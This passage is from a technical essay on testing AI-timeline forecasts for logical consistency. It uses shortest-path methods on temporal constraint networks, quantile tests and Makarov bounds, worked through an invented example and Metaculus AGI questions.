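You can stop earlier if you find a loop among the predecessors. Cherkassky and Goldberg (1999) explain in *Negative-cycle detection algorithms* that any such loop corresponds to a negative cycle. In the example, the loop is complete by the end of pass 3. But Cherkassky and Goldberg also show that a loop can appear and then disappear, so not finding one before pass n doesn't prove that the forecasts are consistent.

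The answer is easy to check in both cases. *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (Comin and Rizzi, 2018) says that the algorithm produces either a valid schedule or a negative cycle that proves the inconsistency. With the deadline for D at 3.5, the distances settle at −3, −2, −1 and 0. Subtracting Z's distance of −3 gives the dates 1, 2 and 3 for C, A and D, which anyone can compare with the original forecasts. If there is a contradiction, a reader can confirm it without trusting the program by adding up four numbers.

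### Which algorithm to use

With n points and m arrows, Bellman–Ford takes on the order of n × m steps, compared with n³ for Floyd–Warshall. For 40 points and 100 arrows, that is about 4,000 steps against 64,000, and a computer does either almost instantly. Speed matters much more in automated planning, where a program may have to check millions of partial plans. *P3C*, by Planken, de Weerdt and van der Krogt, presents a faster algorithm for that purpose, but a table of forecasts is far too small to need it.

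Bellman–Ford is better for finding a contradiction and the statements that cause it. Once the forecasts have passed the check, Floyd–Warshall is more useful because its table contains the tightest bound on the gap between each pair of milestones. The next section uses these bounds to narrow the dates.

You can also use the Floyd–Warshall table of a consistent network to test one more forecast. By Hunsberger's rule, adding T_j − T_i ≤ c keeps the network consistent exactly when d(j,i) + c is at least zero. If you remove the deadline for D from the example, the remaining six bounds are consistent and the distance from D to Z is −3, so any new deadline for D must be at least 3. If ten people offer ten different dates for wide deployment, you can test each one by comparing it with the start of 2030, without running the algorithm again.

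### When there is more than one contradiction

Bellman–Ford gives you one negative cycle, and there may be others. Suppose the forecaster in the example also says that A will exist no later than 1.8, which is in October 2028. This adds an arrow from Z to A and creates a second contradiction:

Z → A → C → Z: 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2.

If the algorithm finds the longer cycle first, the forecaster might move the deadline for D to 3. That resolves the clash of half a year, but the clash of 0.2 years remains because its cycle doesn't include D. If the forecaster instead allows the training run to finish half a year earlier, both contradictions disappear, since both cycles use the earliest date for C. So the forecaster has to run the check again after each change until it finds no negative cycle.

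Loosening a bound makes an arrow longer, so it can never create a new contradiction. Moving a whole range can create one, because it loosens one bound and tightens the other. If the forecaster moves the training run from 2028 to 2027, the earliest date falls from 1 to 0, which loosens that bound, but the latest date falls from 2 to 1, which tightens the other. A forecast that was consistent with 2028 may now contradict 2027.

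Several people may also have given a bound for the same pair of milestones. A program that keeps only the strictest bound will hide the others. For example, suppose one person expects D by 2.5 and another by 2.8, and both deadlines are impossible. The check reports only the first, and you discover the problem with the second only after removing the first. Keeping a separate arrow for each statement, labeled with its source, is safer.

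### Forecasts with alternatives

Some forecasts describe two routes with different dates, such as "this capability will come either through scaling by 2028 or through a new method after 2032". A single range covering both routes would also include 2030, which the forecaster has ruled out, so you make a separate network for each route and test each one. The forecast is consistent if at least one network is.

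In the invented example, suppose that algorithms become ten times as efficient either through steady refinement by the end of 2028 (A ≤ 2) or through a new method from the start of 2033 (A ≥ 6). Let the deadline for D be 3.5. The network for steady refinement is consistent, though only just, as it requires C to come at exactly 1 and A at exactly 2. In the network for the new method, we should drop the limit of 2.1 years between C and A, because it assumed steady progress. This network still fails:

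Z → D → A → Z: 3.5 − 1 − 6 = −3.5.

So a forecaster who sticks to a prediction of wide deployment by mid-2030 can't also expect the system to come from the new method. The forecast as a whole is consistent, but the check rules out one of the two routes.

With several such choices, you need a network for every combination. The commuting example in Dechter and colleagues has four combinations. John goes to work by car or by bus, and the bus takes at least an hour. Fred goes by car or in a carpool, and the carpool takes at least 40 minutes. John leaves home no earlier than 7:10 and arrives at most 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. Fred is at work by 8:10. Three of the combinations are possible, but John can't take the bus if Fred takes the carpool. The bus would get John to work at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred can't have left before 7:50, and the carpool would get him to work at 8:30 at the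 earliest. You would miss this contradiction if you tested the choices separately, because the bus and the carpool are each possible.

Each choice between two alternatives doubles the number of networks to test. Ten choices give 1,024 networks, which a computer can test in about a second, but thirty give more than a billion. You can often avoid testing all of them by making the choices one at a time and running the check after each. If the choices so far produce a negative cycle, no later choice can remove it, so you can skip every combination that starts with those choices.

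When dates have alternatives, there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Dechter and colleagues include a proof, credited to Davis, that this general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The proof translates map colouring into dates. Each country gets a date of 1, 2 or 3 to represent its colour, and neighbouring countries must have different dates. Suitable dates exist exactly when three colours are enough for the map, so a fast test for dates with alternatives would also be a fast test for map colouring.

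The shortest-path method can miss a contradiction when a pair of dates has more than one allowed range. Suppose there are four product launches, each on 1 January of 2027, 2028 or 2029, with no two on the same day. You can find dates for any three of them, but not for all four. The Floyd–Warshall update uses only three dates at a time, which is enough when each pair has a single range but can fail to detect a conflict among four launches like these.

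Alternatives are easier to check when each choice concerns only the calendar date of one milestone, as in "by 2028 or after 2032", and the rest of the network stays the same. There are fast methods for any number of such choices. Sartori, Smet and Vanden Berghe (2023) compare several of them in *Models and algorithms for simple disjunctive temporal problems*, and note that researchers have studied this problem under at least three names. It is easier because you can work forwards in time. You compute the earliest possible date for each milestone, and if one falls in a forbidden gap, you move it to the start of the next allowed period and compute the dates again. Dates only move later, so the process ends after at most as many moves as there are allowed periods. The example with the new method is not of this kind, because the choice of route also changed the permitted gap between C and A.

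Alternatives also arise when a training run (C) finishes three months after the later of its two prerequisites, the data centre (G) and the chips (H). Then either C − G ≤ 0.25 or C − H ≤ 0.25. Comin and Rizzi describe an algorithm that avoids testing every combination when all the alternatives in a network have this "last of several" form. For a single training run with two prerequisites, testing both networks is simpler.

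## Narrowing the dates that pass the check

Forecasts that pass the check often include dates that the rest of the forecast rules out. In the invented example, the forecaster allows the large training run (C) to finish at any time in 2028. Suppose the forecaster has resolved the contradiction by moving the deadline for wide deployment (D) from mid-2029 to mid-2030. At least two years must pass between C and D, so the run has to finish by mid-2028, which rules out the second half of that year. The shortest distances from the previous section show all such dates at once.

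### The minimal network

Let d_ij be the length of the shortest path from i to j in the distance graph. That path shows that T_j − T_i is at most d_ij. The shortest path back from j to i shows that T_i − T_j is at most d_ji, so T_j − T_i is at least −d_ji. The gap between the two milestones therefore lies in the range

[−d_ji, d_ij].

If you calculate this range for every pair, including pairs that nobody made a forecast about, you get what Dechter and colleagues call the minimal network. It allows exactly the same sets of dates as the original statements.

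The ranges can't be any narrower, because every value in them occurs in some full set of valid dates. Requiring T_j − T_i = v, for any value v in the range, adds an arrow of length v from i to j and one of length −v from j to i. A cycle that uses the first arrow and returns through the old ones has length at least v + d_ji, which isn't negative because v ≥ −d_ji. A cycle that uses the second has length at least d_ij − v, which isn't negative because v ≤ d_ij. The two new arrows together form a cycle of length zero. There is still no negative cycle, so valid dates with T_j − T_i = v exist.

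With the deadline for D at 3.5, in years from 1 January 2027, the shortest distances are:

| From | to Z | to C | to A | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The first row contains the latest date for each milestone. The first column contains the earliest dates with their signs reversed. The other entries give the gaps:

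| Range | As stated | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| C (training run) | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 |
| A (system with tenfold better algorithms) | none | 2 to 2.5 |
| D (wide deployment) | up to 3.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| From C to A | 1 to 2.1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| From A to D | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| From C to D | none | 2 to 2.5 |

The forecaster never gave a date for A, but the other statements place it in the first half of 2029.

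If you need only the calendar dates, you can find them in a spreadsheet. You start with the stated dates and go through all the statements in repeated rounds, using each statement to tighten the earliest and latest dates of its two milestones. *Multiagent Simple Temporal Problem* (Kong, Lee and Li, 2017) proves that this gives the exact ranges and that, if the forecasts are consistent, the ranges stop changing within as many rounds as there are milestones. It makes sense to stop then, because contradictory forecasts can keep the ranges changing for much longer. In an example from *Global Difference Constraint Propagation for Constraint Programming* (Kletzander, Dekker and colleagues, 2026), two statements contradict each other by 2, and each step removes only two values from a range that may contain thousands.

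### What the narrowed dates imply about growth rates

You can convert the narrowed gaps back into growth rates. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency now has to take at most 1.5 years, so efficiency must multiply by at least 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6, each year. The forecaster originally allowed a factor of 3, which is no longer possible, and the upper limit is still a factor of 10.

The training run is a hundred times larger than the mid-2025 run and must now come 2.5 to 3 years after it. Training compute must therefore grow 4.6 to 6.3 times a year, whereas the original range for C allowed growth as slow as 3.7 times. (The two lower limits are equal because a hundredfold increase in three years is the same rate as a tenfold increase in a year and a half.)

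Someone who accepts the forecaster's dates must also accept these rates. The range for compute overlaps most of Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6. The range for algorithms includes Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6, but not Tadepalli's average of 2.5 or Gundlach's 1.6. The dates also require quick adoption. The forecaster allowed up to three years between the system and its wide deployment, but the deadline leaves at most a year and a half.

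Narrowing the dates also makes the deadlines for prerequisites earlier. If the run and the building of a data centre take as long as assumed earlier, construction must have started by late February 2026 instead of late August.

A narrowed range looks more precise than the statements used to derive it, but it depends on all of them being true. A later section covers what happens when some are false.

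### Choosing dates from the ranges

Taking the earliest date in every range always gives a valid set, in this case 1, 2 and 3. Taking the latest date in every range is also valid, and gives 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Kong and colleagues point out that any weighted average of these two sets is valid as well, so you can use all the midpoints.

But you can't freely mix values from different ranges. For example, C can be 1.5 and A can be 2, but not both, because A has to come at least a year after C. The earliest dates leave half a year to spare before the deadline for D. Each range is half a year wide because a delay to any one milestone could use up all of that time, but the three milestones have to share it. If you drew the three dates at random from their ranges, only one combination in six would be valid.

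The growth rates have the same problem. Compute growth of 5 times a year and algorithmic progress of 6 times a year are each within the narrowed range. With both, the run finishes at 1.36 and the system exists at 2.65, so wide deployment comes at 3.65 at the earliest, almost eight weeks after the deadline. If compute grows 5 times a year, algorithms have to improve by at least 7.6 times a year to meet the deadline.

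You can build your own valid set by choosing one date at a time and narrowing the remaining ranges after each choice. If you put A at 2.25, around the start of April 2029, the gaps in the minimal network require C to be between 1 and 1.25, and D between 3.25 and 3.5. Dechter and colleagues prove that this method always leaves a valid date for each remaining choice, whatever order you choose the dates in. The original ranges don't guarantee this, even after one choice. For example, C = 2 is within its stated range but leaves no valid date for D.

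Sometimes people need date ranges they can choose from independently, for instance when each team plans around its own milestone. In *Flexibility and Decoupling in the Simple Temporal Problem*, Wilson, Klos and colleagues argue that measures of a schedule's flexibility overstate it when they ignore how events depend on each other, and propose a measure based on independent ranges. In *Temporal Flexibility Revisited*, Mountakis, Klos and Witteveen (2015) give an example with three events that must happen in order between times 0 and 50. Each event has a range of 50, so the ranges total 150, but independent ranges can total at most 50.

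Ranges are independent if every constraint T_j − T_i ≤ c still holds for the latest date allowed for j and the earliest date allowed for i. In the AI example, independent ranges can add up to half a year. One option is to give each milestone two months:

- C in January or February 2028
- A in March or April 2029
- D in May or June 2030

Any combination of dates from these three ranges is valid.

### Which bounds matter

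A bound is redundant if the other statements already imply it. You can test a bound T_j − T_i ≤ c by removing its arrow and finding the shortest path from i to j. The bound is redundant if that path is no longer than c. Otherwise it is binding, meaning that removing it would allow new sets of dates.

You can often tell from the table of distances. If the entry for a pair is smaller than the stated bound, the bound is redundant. Three of the seven bounds in the example are redundant:

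- C comes no later than 2 (the table gives 1.5).
- A comes at most 2.1 years after C (the table gives 1.5).
- D comes at most 3 years after A (the table gives 1.5).

The other four are binding. They are the bounds that caused the contradiction when the deadline for D was 2.5.

If the entry equals the stated bound, you need to check whether another path has the same length. Suppose the forecaster also said that A comes no earlier than 2. The table gives that date too, but the bound is redundant because it follows from the earliest date for C and the one-year minimum between C and A.

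It's better to mark redundant bounds than to delete them, because a redundant bound may become binding when another bound changes. If the forecaster moved the deadline for D past the start of 2031, the latest date for C would become binding. The maximum gap between C and A would become binding at 4.1, and the maximum gap between A and D at 5.

Deleting several redundant ranges at once can also lose information. Lee, Li and colleagues give an example with an exact gap in *On Redundancy in Simple Temporal Networks*. In a forecasting version, someone expects a system in 2028, wide use in 2030, and exactly two years between them. Each date range follows from the other and the gap, so each is redundant, but deleting both leaves no dates. This can easily happen when a forecaster has calculated one date from the other. Lee and colleagues prove that you can remove all redundant ranges together if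 the narrowed network has no exact gaps.

### Which forecast to research next

If you want a better estimate of one date, you can tighten each bound in turn by the same amount and see how much that date's range narrows. For example, D's range is 3 to 3.5. Tightening any of the three binding "at least" or "no earlier" bounds by three months moves D's earliest date to 3.25, and tightening the deadline by three months moves its latest date to 3.25. Tightening any of the redundant bounds by three months doesn't change the range, so research on whether the training run might slip to the end of 2028 would not help with D.

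The four binding bounds have equal effects here, so which one to research depends on how far research could plausibly move it. If compute grows by at most a factor of 6 a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, C comes no earlier than 1.07 and the earliest date for D moves by less than a month. If algorithmic efficiency grows by at most a factor of 6 a year instead of 10, A comes at least 1.29 years after C and the earliest date for D moves by more than three months. Algorithmic progress looks like the better subject to research, at least if someone can measure it well enough to settle the question.

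Research can also show that a bound was too strict, so each bound is worth loosening too. If the gap between A and D could be as short as three months, wide deployment could come as early as 2.25, in spring 2029.

Loosening the deadline for D has the largest effect. Without that deadline, the remaining statements allow wide deployment as late as 7.1, in early 2034. The forecasts about compute, algorithms and adoption support "not before 2030", but "by mid-2030" is based only on the forecaster's separate judgement. I would start by asking where that judgement came from.

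### When a milestone happens or a deadline passes

New information about a pair of milestones is itself a constraint, T_j − T_i ≤ c. As before, it is inconsistent with the others if c is less than −d_ji. Hunsberger divides the constraints that pass this test into two kinds:

- If c is at least d_ij, the new constraint is redundant.
- If c is between −d_ji and d_ij, it is informative and narrows at least one range.

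In the example, a new forecast of wide deployment by 4 is redundant, and one by 3.2 is informative. When a forecast is informative, you can update the table without starting again by replacing d(r,s) with d(r,i) + c + d(j,s) for every pair of points r and s where that is smaller. This works because any shorter path must use the new arrow from i to j.

When a milestone happens, its exact date adds two constraints, one ruling out later dates and the other ruling out earlier ones. Suppose the training run finishes at 1.25, around the start of April 2028. A must then come between 2.25 and 2.5, and D between 3.25 and 3.5. The tenfold gain in efficiency must now take at most 1.25 years, so algorithmic efficiency must grow by a factor of at least 6.3 a year. If the run had finished on the first possible day, 1 January 2028, the ranges for A and D would have stayed the same.

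A milestone that hasn't happened yet also narrows the possible dates, because it can't happen earlier than today. If the run is still unfinished in mid-2028, the whole half-year is used up, and the only valid dates left are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If it remains unfinished after that, the forecasts contradict each other. The prediction of wide deployment by mid-2030 can therefore fail two years before its deadline, provided the forecaster stands by the two minimum gaps.

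Sometimes an event shows that another should already have happened. In a scheduling example from Hunsberger, a program carries out one event at time 5 and only then finds that another had to happen at time 4. If a developer announces system A at 2.25, the training run must have finished by 1.25, a year earlier. If nobody knows of that run, either the developer kept it secret or one of the statements is false.

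The quick update works only when you add or tighten a constraint. If the forecaster withdraws the deadline for D, the maximum gap between C and A should return to 2.1 years, but the table contains only the narrowed value of 1.5 and no record of where it came from. *Towards a Dynamic Algorithm for the Simple Temporal Problem* (ten Thije, 2011) presents an algorithm for loosening and removing constraints in large networks. For a table of forecasts, it is simpler to keep the original statements and recalculate the distances.

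## Checking dates that are stated as probabilities

Many people forecast AI with probabilities instead of firm bounds, and others often quote only their medians. Subtracting one median from another seems like a natural way to check them. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* did this with three Metaculus questions. Users' median date was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first "general" AI, about 57 months later. But on a separate question about the gap, their median was only 25.82 months. The post dates from 2022 or later, since the gap question opened on 30 December 2021.

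The post asks whether the forecasts are inconsistent or the questions differ. The questions do differ, but the difference makes the mismatch look worse. The medians are still compatible.

### What the three questions ask

Weakly general AI is a fairly modest target. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, solve 90% of a set of common-sense language puzzles, match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

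To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it and assemble a 1:8 model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% accuracy on a broad set of exam questions and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. The version quoted in the forum post also requires at least 75% in every exam subject, but that condition is no longer in the text saved in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Older and newer medians are therefore for slightly different milestones.

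*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) counts the months from weak AGI to the first *superintelligent* AI, not to general AI. The forum post treats the two as the same milestone. But in a discussion under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo quotes a much more demanding definition: an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in that field.

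Such an AI could presumably build the Ferrari and pass the other tests too. (There is a loophole, because superintelligence may consist of several specialised systems, while general AI has to be a single one.) So superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI, and the gap from weak AGI to superintelligence should be the longer one. The forecasts seem to put it the other way round, and they still did in October 2026:

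| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Time between these medians | Median gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 months | 25.8 months |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

All the values in a comparison should come from the same day. Metaculus's median date for general AI was still February 2033 on 20 June 2026, and it moved by more than two years in the following four months.

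### Why medians don't subtract

Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. Milestone A comes before milestone B in each of them:

| Future | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |
| 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median for A is 2026 and the median for B is 2031, five years apart, but the median gap between A and B is one year. The forecaster hasn't made a mistake, because both medians happen to come from the same future, in which the gap is unusually long. A comment under the forum post makes the same point about the Metaculus medians.

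In fact, a median gap can't contradict two median dates at all, as long as the median for A is earlier than the median for B. You can always build two equally likely futures that fit. For the figures in the forum post, these would do:

- Weakly general AI comes on 1 April 2026, and general AI and superintelligence both come in 2040.
- Weakly general AI comes on 1 January 2030, and general AI and superintelligence both come on 1 January 2031.

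Weakly general AI then has a 50% chance of arriving by 14 April 2026, general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 26 January 2031, and the gap between them has a 50% chance of being at most 25.82 months. These two futures only have to be possible, even if nobody finds them plausible.

If both means exist, the mean gap equals the mean date of B minus the mean date of A, however the two dates depend on each other. In the three futures above, the mean date is about 2030.3 for A and 2032.7 for B, and the mean gap is about 2.3 years.

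Forecasters rarely give means for AI dates, and a small chance of a very late date can dominate the mean. In July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 29.87 months but put 12.1% on more than 600 months. Even if every outcome is as short as the published figures allow, the mean gap is at least 97 months. It could be far longer, because the forecast sets no upper limit on the outcomes beyond 600 months. If there is any chance that a milestone never happens, its date has no finite mean.

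### A test that works at every quantile

If A has to come before B, then whenever B has happened by some date, A has too. So for every date, the probability that A has happened by then must be at least the probability that B has. If the forecasts give B a higher probability than A for even one date, they are inconsistent.

Comparing quantiles, the dates by which a milestone reaches a stated probability, is often easier. The median is the 50% quantile, and the lower and upper quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. If A has to come before B, every quantile of A must be no later than the same quantile of B.

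The same test works for a whole network. Suppose we have a separate probability distribution for each milestone and a set of difference constraints that the forecaster regards as certain. A joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of dates, can match all the separate distributions and satisfy all the constraints if and only if the dates at each quantile satisfy the constraints. If the dates at any quantile violate a constraint, the forecasts are incoherent.

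To prove this, write q_i(u) for the date at which the probability of milestone i reaches u.

Suppose first that a suitable joint distribution exists, and take any constraint T_j − T_i ≤ c. Whenever milestone i has happened by date t, milestone j has happened by t + c, so j is at least as likely to have happened by t + c as i is by t. The probability of i by q_i(u) is at least u, so the probability of j by q_i(u) + c is also at least u. Therefore j reaches probability u no later than q_i(u) + c, which means q_j(u) − q_i(u) ≤ c.

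Suppose the dates at every quantile satisfy the network. We draw one random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and give each milestone i the date q_i(u). Each milestone then has exactly the distribution the forecaster stated, and every constraint holds for every value of u.

This uses the theory of stochastic ordering. In 1965, Volker Strassen proved a much more general theorem about when two distributions can be combined into a joint distribution so that a required relation between their values always holds.

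You run the shortest-path check once for each quantile. In the invented example, the medians can pass while a later quantile fails. Suppose the forecaster replaces all the calendar bounds with probabilities, but remains certain that A (the system with better algorithms) follows C (the training run) by 1 to 2.1 years and that D (wide deployment) follows A by 1 to 3 years. Times are still in years from 1 January 2027.

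| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| A | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Gap from C to A | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Gap from A to D | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The 10% and 50% columns are fine. In the 90% column, D comes only 0.7 years after A, which gives a negative cycle:

Z → D → A → Z: 5.2 − 1 − 4.5 = −0.3.

The forecaster is 90% sure of wide deployment (D) by 5.2. Deployment by 5.2 requires the system to exist by 4.2, so the forecaster should be at least 90% sure that the system will exist by then. But the forecaster doesn't reach 90% until 4.5. Moving the 90% date for D to 5.5 would fix this inconsistency.

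People who estimate each date separately can easily make this mistake. They may allow for a serious delay to the system but forget that this delay would also postpone deployment.

The test doesn't require a complete distribution. If the forecaster gives the same few percentages for every milestone and the dates at each percentage pass, you can fill in the dates between them with straight lines, because a weighted average of two valid sets of dates is also valid. If one milestone has a 20% date and another has a 25% date, you can put both percentages in a single network, with a separate point for each milestone at each percentage. You then add the requirement that a milestone's 20% date is no later than its 25% date, which is another difference constraint.

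On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave these quartiles:

| Question | 25% | 50% | 75% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | 1,800 |
| General AI | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 1,900 |
| Gap to superintelligence | 8.45 months | 28.1 months | 117 months | 357 |

The forecast dates for general AI are about 18, 38 and 83 months later than those for weakly general AI at the three quartiles, so they are in the expected order. That order isn't quite logically required, because a general AI could pass all its own tests without ever playing Montezuma's Revenge, which is one of the tests for weakly general AI.

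One date in the table is odd: the lower quartile for weakly general AI was already a month in the past, although the question was still open. A milestone known not to have happened can't have a 25% chance of having happened by last month. Some users may have forgotten to update their forecasts, which is one of the explanations that commenters offer for the mismatch in the forum post. Others may think that a system announced by September will turn out to meet the criteria once somebody tests it. In that case the early date isn't a mistake, because the milestone may have happened without anyone knowing.

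### When someone forecasts the gap separately

A separate forecast of the gap between two milestones needs another test, because the two date distributions limit the gap but don't determine it. Let X and Y be the dates of the milestones, and suppose we want the probability that Y comes at most d years after X.

Take any date t. If X has happened by t and the gap is at most d, then Y has happened by t + d. So if X is more likely by t than Y is by t + d, the difference between these probabilities must belong to futures with a gap longer than d:

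P(Y − X ≤ d) ≤ 1 − [P(X ≤ t) − P(Y ≤ t + d)].

There is a similar lower bound. If X happens after t and Y happens by t + d, the gap is shorter than d, so

P(Y − X ≤ d) ≥ P(Y ≤ t + d) − P(X ≤ t).

Both hold for every t, so you try different dates and keep the strictest result, with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. Mathematicians call the results Makarov bounds, after G. D. Makarov, who published the corresponding bounds for sums in 1981. For any single value of d, they are the best possible bounds if you know nothing about how X and Y depend on each other.

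Even when the date distributions for two events are fixed, the probability of a given gap between the events can vary widely. Suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037, and Y anywhere from the start of 2030 to the start of 2040. The two distributions are exactly three years apart at every quantile, but the probability of a gap of at most one year can be anything from 0 to 80% without changing either distribution. The probability is zero if Y always comes three years after X. It is 80% if Y comes one year after X when X falls in 2029 or later, and eleven years after X when X falls before 2029.

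For the Metaculus dates, the strictest limit on the chance of a short gap comes from setting t to 1 November 2029. Weakly general AI has a 75% chance of existing by then, and general AI has less than a 50% chance of existing a year later. So there must be at least a 25% chance that the gap between them is longer than a year. If Metaculus users had also given an 80% chance that general AI would follow within a year, they would have contradicted these dates.

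Their actual gap forecast ends at superintelligence, for which there is no date in the table. But if superintelligence comes no earlier than general AI, a short gap to superintelligence also requires a short gap to general AI, so the upper bound still applies. The gap forecast passes. Here are four equally likely futures that match all nine published figures, with every milestone on the first day of the month:

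| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 2028 | Mar 2028 | Jun 2028 | 5 months |
| 2 | Jan 2030 | Jul 2030 | Jan 2032 | 24 months |
| 3 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2032 | Jan 2033 | 72 months |
| 4 | Sep 2026 | Jan 2040 | Jan 2041 | 172 months |

So the answer to the forum post's question, at least for the October 2026 figures, is that the Metaculus timelines are not inconsistent.

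These futures need an unusual pattern, though, in which general AI follows quickly when weakly general AI is late and slowly when it is early. Most people would probably expect fast progress to bring all the milestones forward together. If we pair equal quantiles instead, the gap between weakly general and general AI grows from 18 months at the lower quartile to 38 at the median, and the chance that it is at most 28.1 months is about 37%. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence, a harder target, within that same time.

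The forecasts are therefore inconsistent if the milestones speed up and slow down together, but that is an extra assumption and isn't obviously right. Weakly general AI could be late because nobody trains a suitable system on Montezuma's Revenge, and by then general AI might be close.

A gap forecast can stay within the Makarov bounds at every value of d and still be impossible. In the example with X from 2027 to 2037 and Y from 2030 to 2040, suppose a forecaster says the gap is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 13 years. This forecast stays within the bounds for every d, but its mean gap is 8 years. The means of X and Y are only 3 years apart, so the three forecasts can't all be right.

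For a complete test, you can divide time into steps and treat the probability of each pair of dates for X and Y as an unknown. Each probability in the stated distributions for X, Y and the gap is a sum of these unknowns, so you can use linear programming to check whether any set of values fits all three distributions. Quarterly steps over twenty years give 6,400 unknowns, which is a small problem for a computer.

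### Milestones that may never happen

A forecaster may think a milestone might never happen. The simplest way to include this possibility is to treat "never" as a date later than all others. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, all quantiles above 80% are "never", and the test works as before.

If A has to come before B, the probability that B never happens must be at least as high as the probability that A never happens. If B has to follow A within a fixed time, the probability that B never happens can't be higher than the probability that A never happens, because B is certain to happen if A does. If both conditions hold, the two probabilities must be equal.

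People can easily break the second rule without noticing. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example gives a 5% chance that the system never exists and a 15% chance that it is never widely deployed, perhaps because governments ban it. Then there is at least a 10% chance that the system exists but is never widely deployed, which contradicts the statement that D comes at most three years after A. The forecaster probably meant "at most three years, if it happens at all", and should either drop the maximum gap from the test or state how likely it is to hold.

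Some forecasts, including those of some expert panels on AGI, give a date that applies only if the milestone happens. Comparing such a date with others requires converting it to an overall probability first. For example, suppose A has to happen before B, and someone gives an 80% chance that B ever happens, with a median of 2040 if it does. Their overall probability of B by 2040 is 40%. This is compatible with an overall median of 2042 for A, since they could give A a 45% chance by 2040 and 50% by 2042. Comparing the two medians directly would wrongly suggest that they expect B before A.

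Metaculus groups "never" with very late dates. In August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put 2.3% after 2200, so the probability that weak AGI never arrives is at most 2.3%. The forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence put 12.1% on more than 600 months, which includes futures where superintelligence never follows. The gap forecast assumes that weak AGI arrives, so getting an overall probability means multiplying its figures by the chance of that happening. Since that chance is at least 97.7%, the figures barely change.

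### Forecasts from different groups

A group's forecasts can fail these tests even if each member's forecasts are coherent. Suppose Ann expects A in 2030 and B in 2032, while Ben expects A in 2040 and B in 2045. If only Ben answers about A and only Ann answers about B, the published dates are 2040 for A and 2032 for B, which is the wrong order.

Different groups of people answer the Metaculus questions. The gap question had 357 forecasters in October 2026, so at most about a fifth of those who forecast a date for general AI can have answered it. A commenter on the forum post suggests that the groups may have different ideas about AI and some people may not know about the other questions.

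There is a possible example from casens' gap question in October 2025. Alongside it, Metaculus listed a similar question about the gap between weak AGI and a "superintelligent oracle", which on the usual meaning of the word is an AI that only answers questions. If an AI that does everything as well as the best humans also counts as an oracle, the oracle can't come later. Two days apart, the forecasts were:

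| Gap from weak AGI to | 25% | 50% | 75% | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent oracle | 5.02 months | 22.4 months | 159 months | 240 |
| Superintelligent AI | 9.46 months | 32.8 months | 135 months | 332 |

The lower quartiles and medians are in the right order, but the upper quartile for the oracle is two years later than the one for superintelligent AI. The forecasts are therefore incoherent if the oracle must arrive no later than superintelligent AI. Anyone who reads "oracle" as a separate product that companies might not bother to build can reject that requirement.

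Having the same people answer every question solves part of the problem. If each of them gives A at least as high a probability as B by every date, their average and median will too. The same is true for fixed minimum and maximum gaps. It also doesn't matter whether you take the median of their probabilities or of their years. Grilo quotes this property from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey, which uses medians for that reason.

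But medians can still produce an impossible forecast of the gap. Suppose each of the three futures from earlier is now the firm prediction of a different person. One expects A in 2025 and B in 2026, another expects A in 2026 and B in 2031, and the third expects A in 2040 and B in 2041. Taking the median probability at every date puts A in 2026 and B in 2031, both with certainty. Doing the same for the gap makes it one year with certainty, which is impossible if the dates are five years apart. Averaging the probabilities avoids this because it gives each of the three futures a probability of one third, which is the coherent forecast we started with.

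Averaging is reliable here only if the same people answer every question and their answers count equally each time. If some of them update one forecast and forget another, the average may mix their current beliefs with those they held a year ago. Another commenter on the forum post suspects that Metaculus has too few users, with too little incentive, to remove such mismatches, and calls them unexploited arbitrage opportunities. Researchers have used the idea of arbitrage to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is, which a later section covers.

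## What follows when the stated ranges are unreliable

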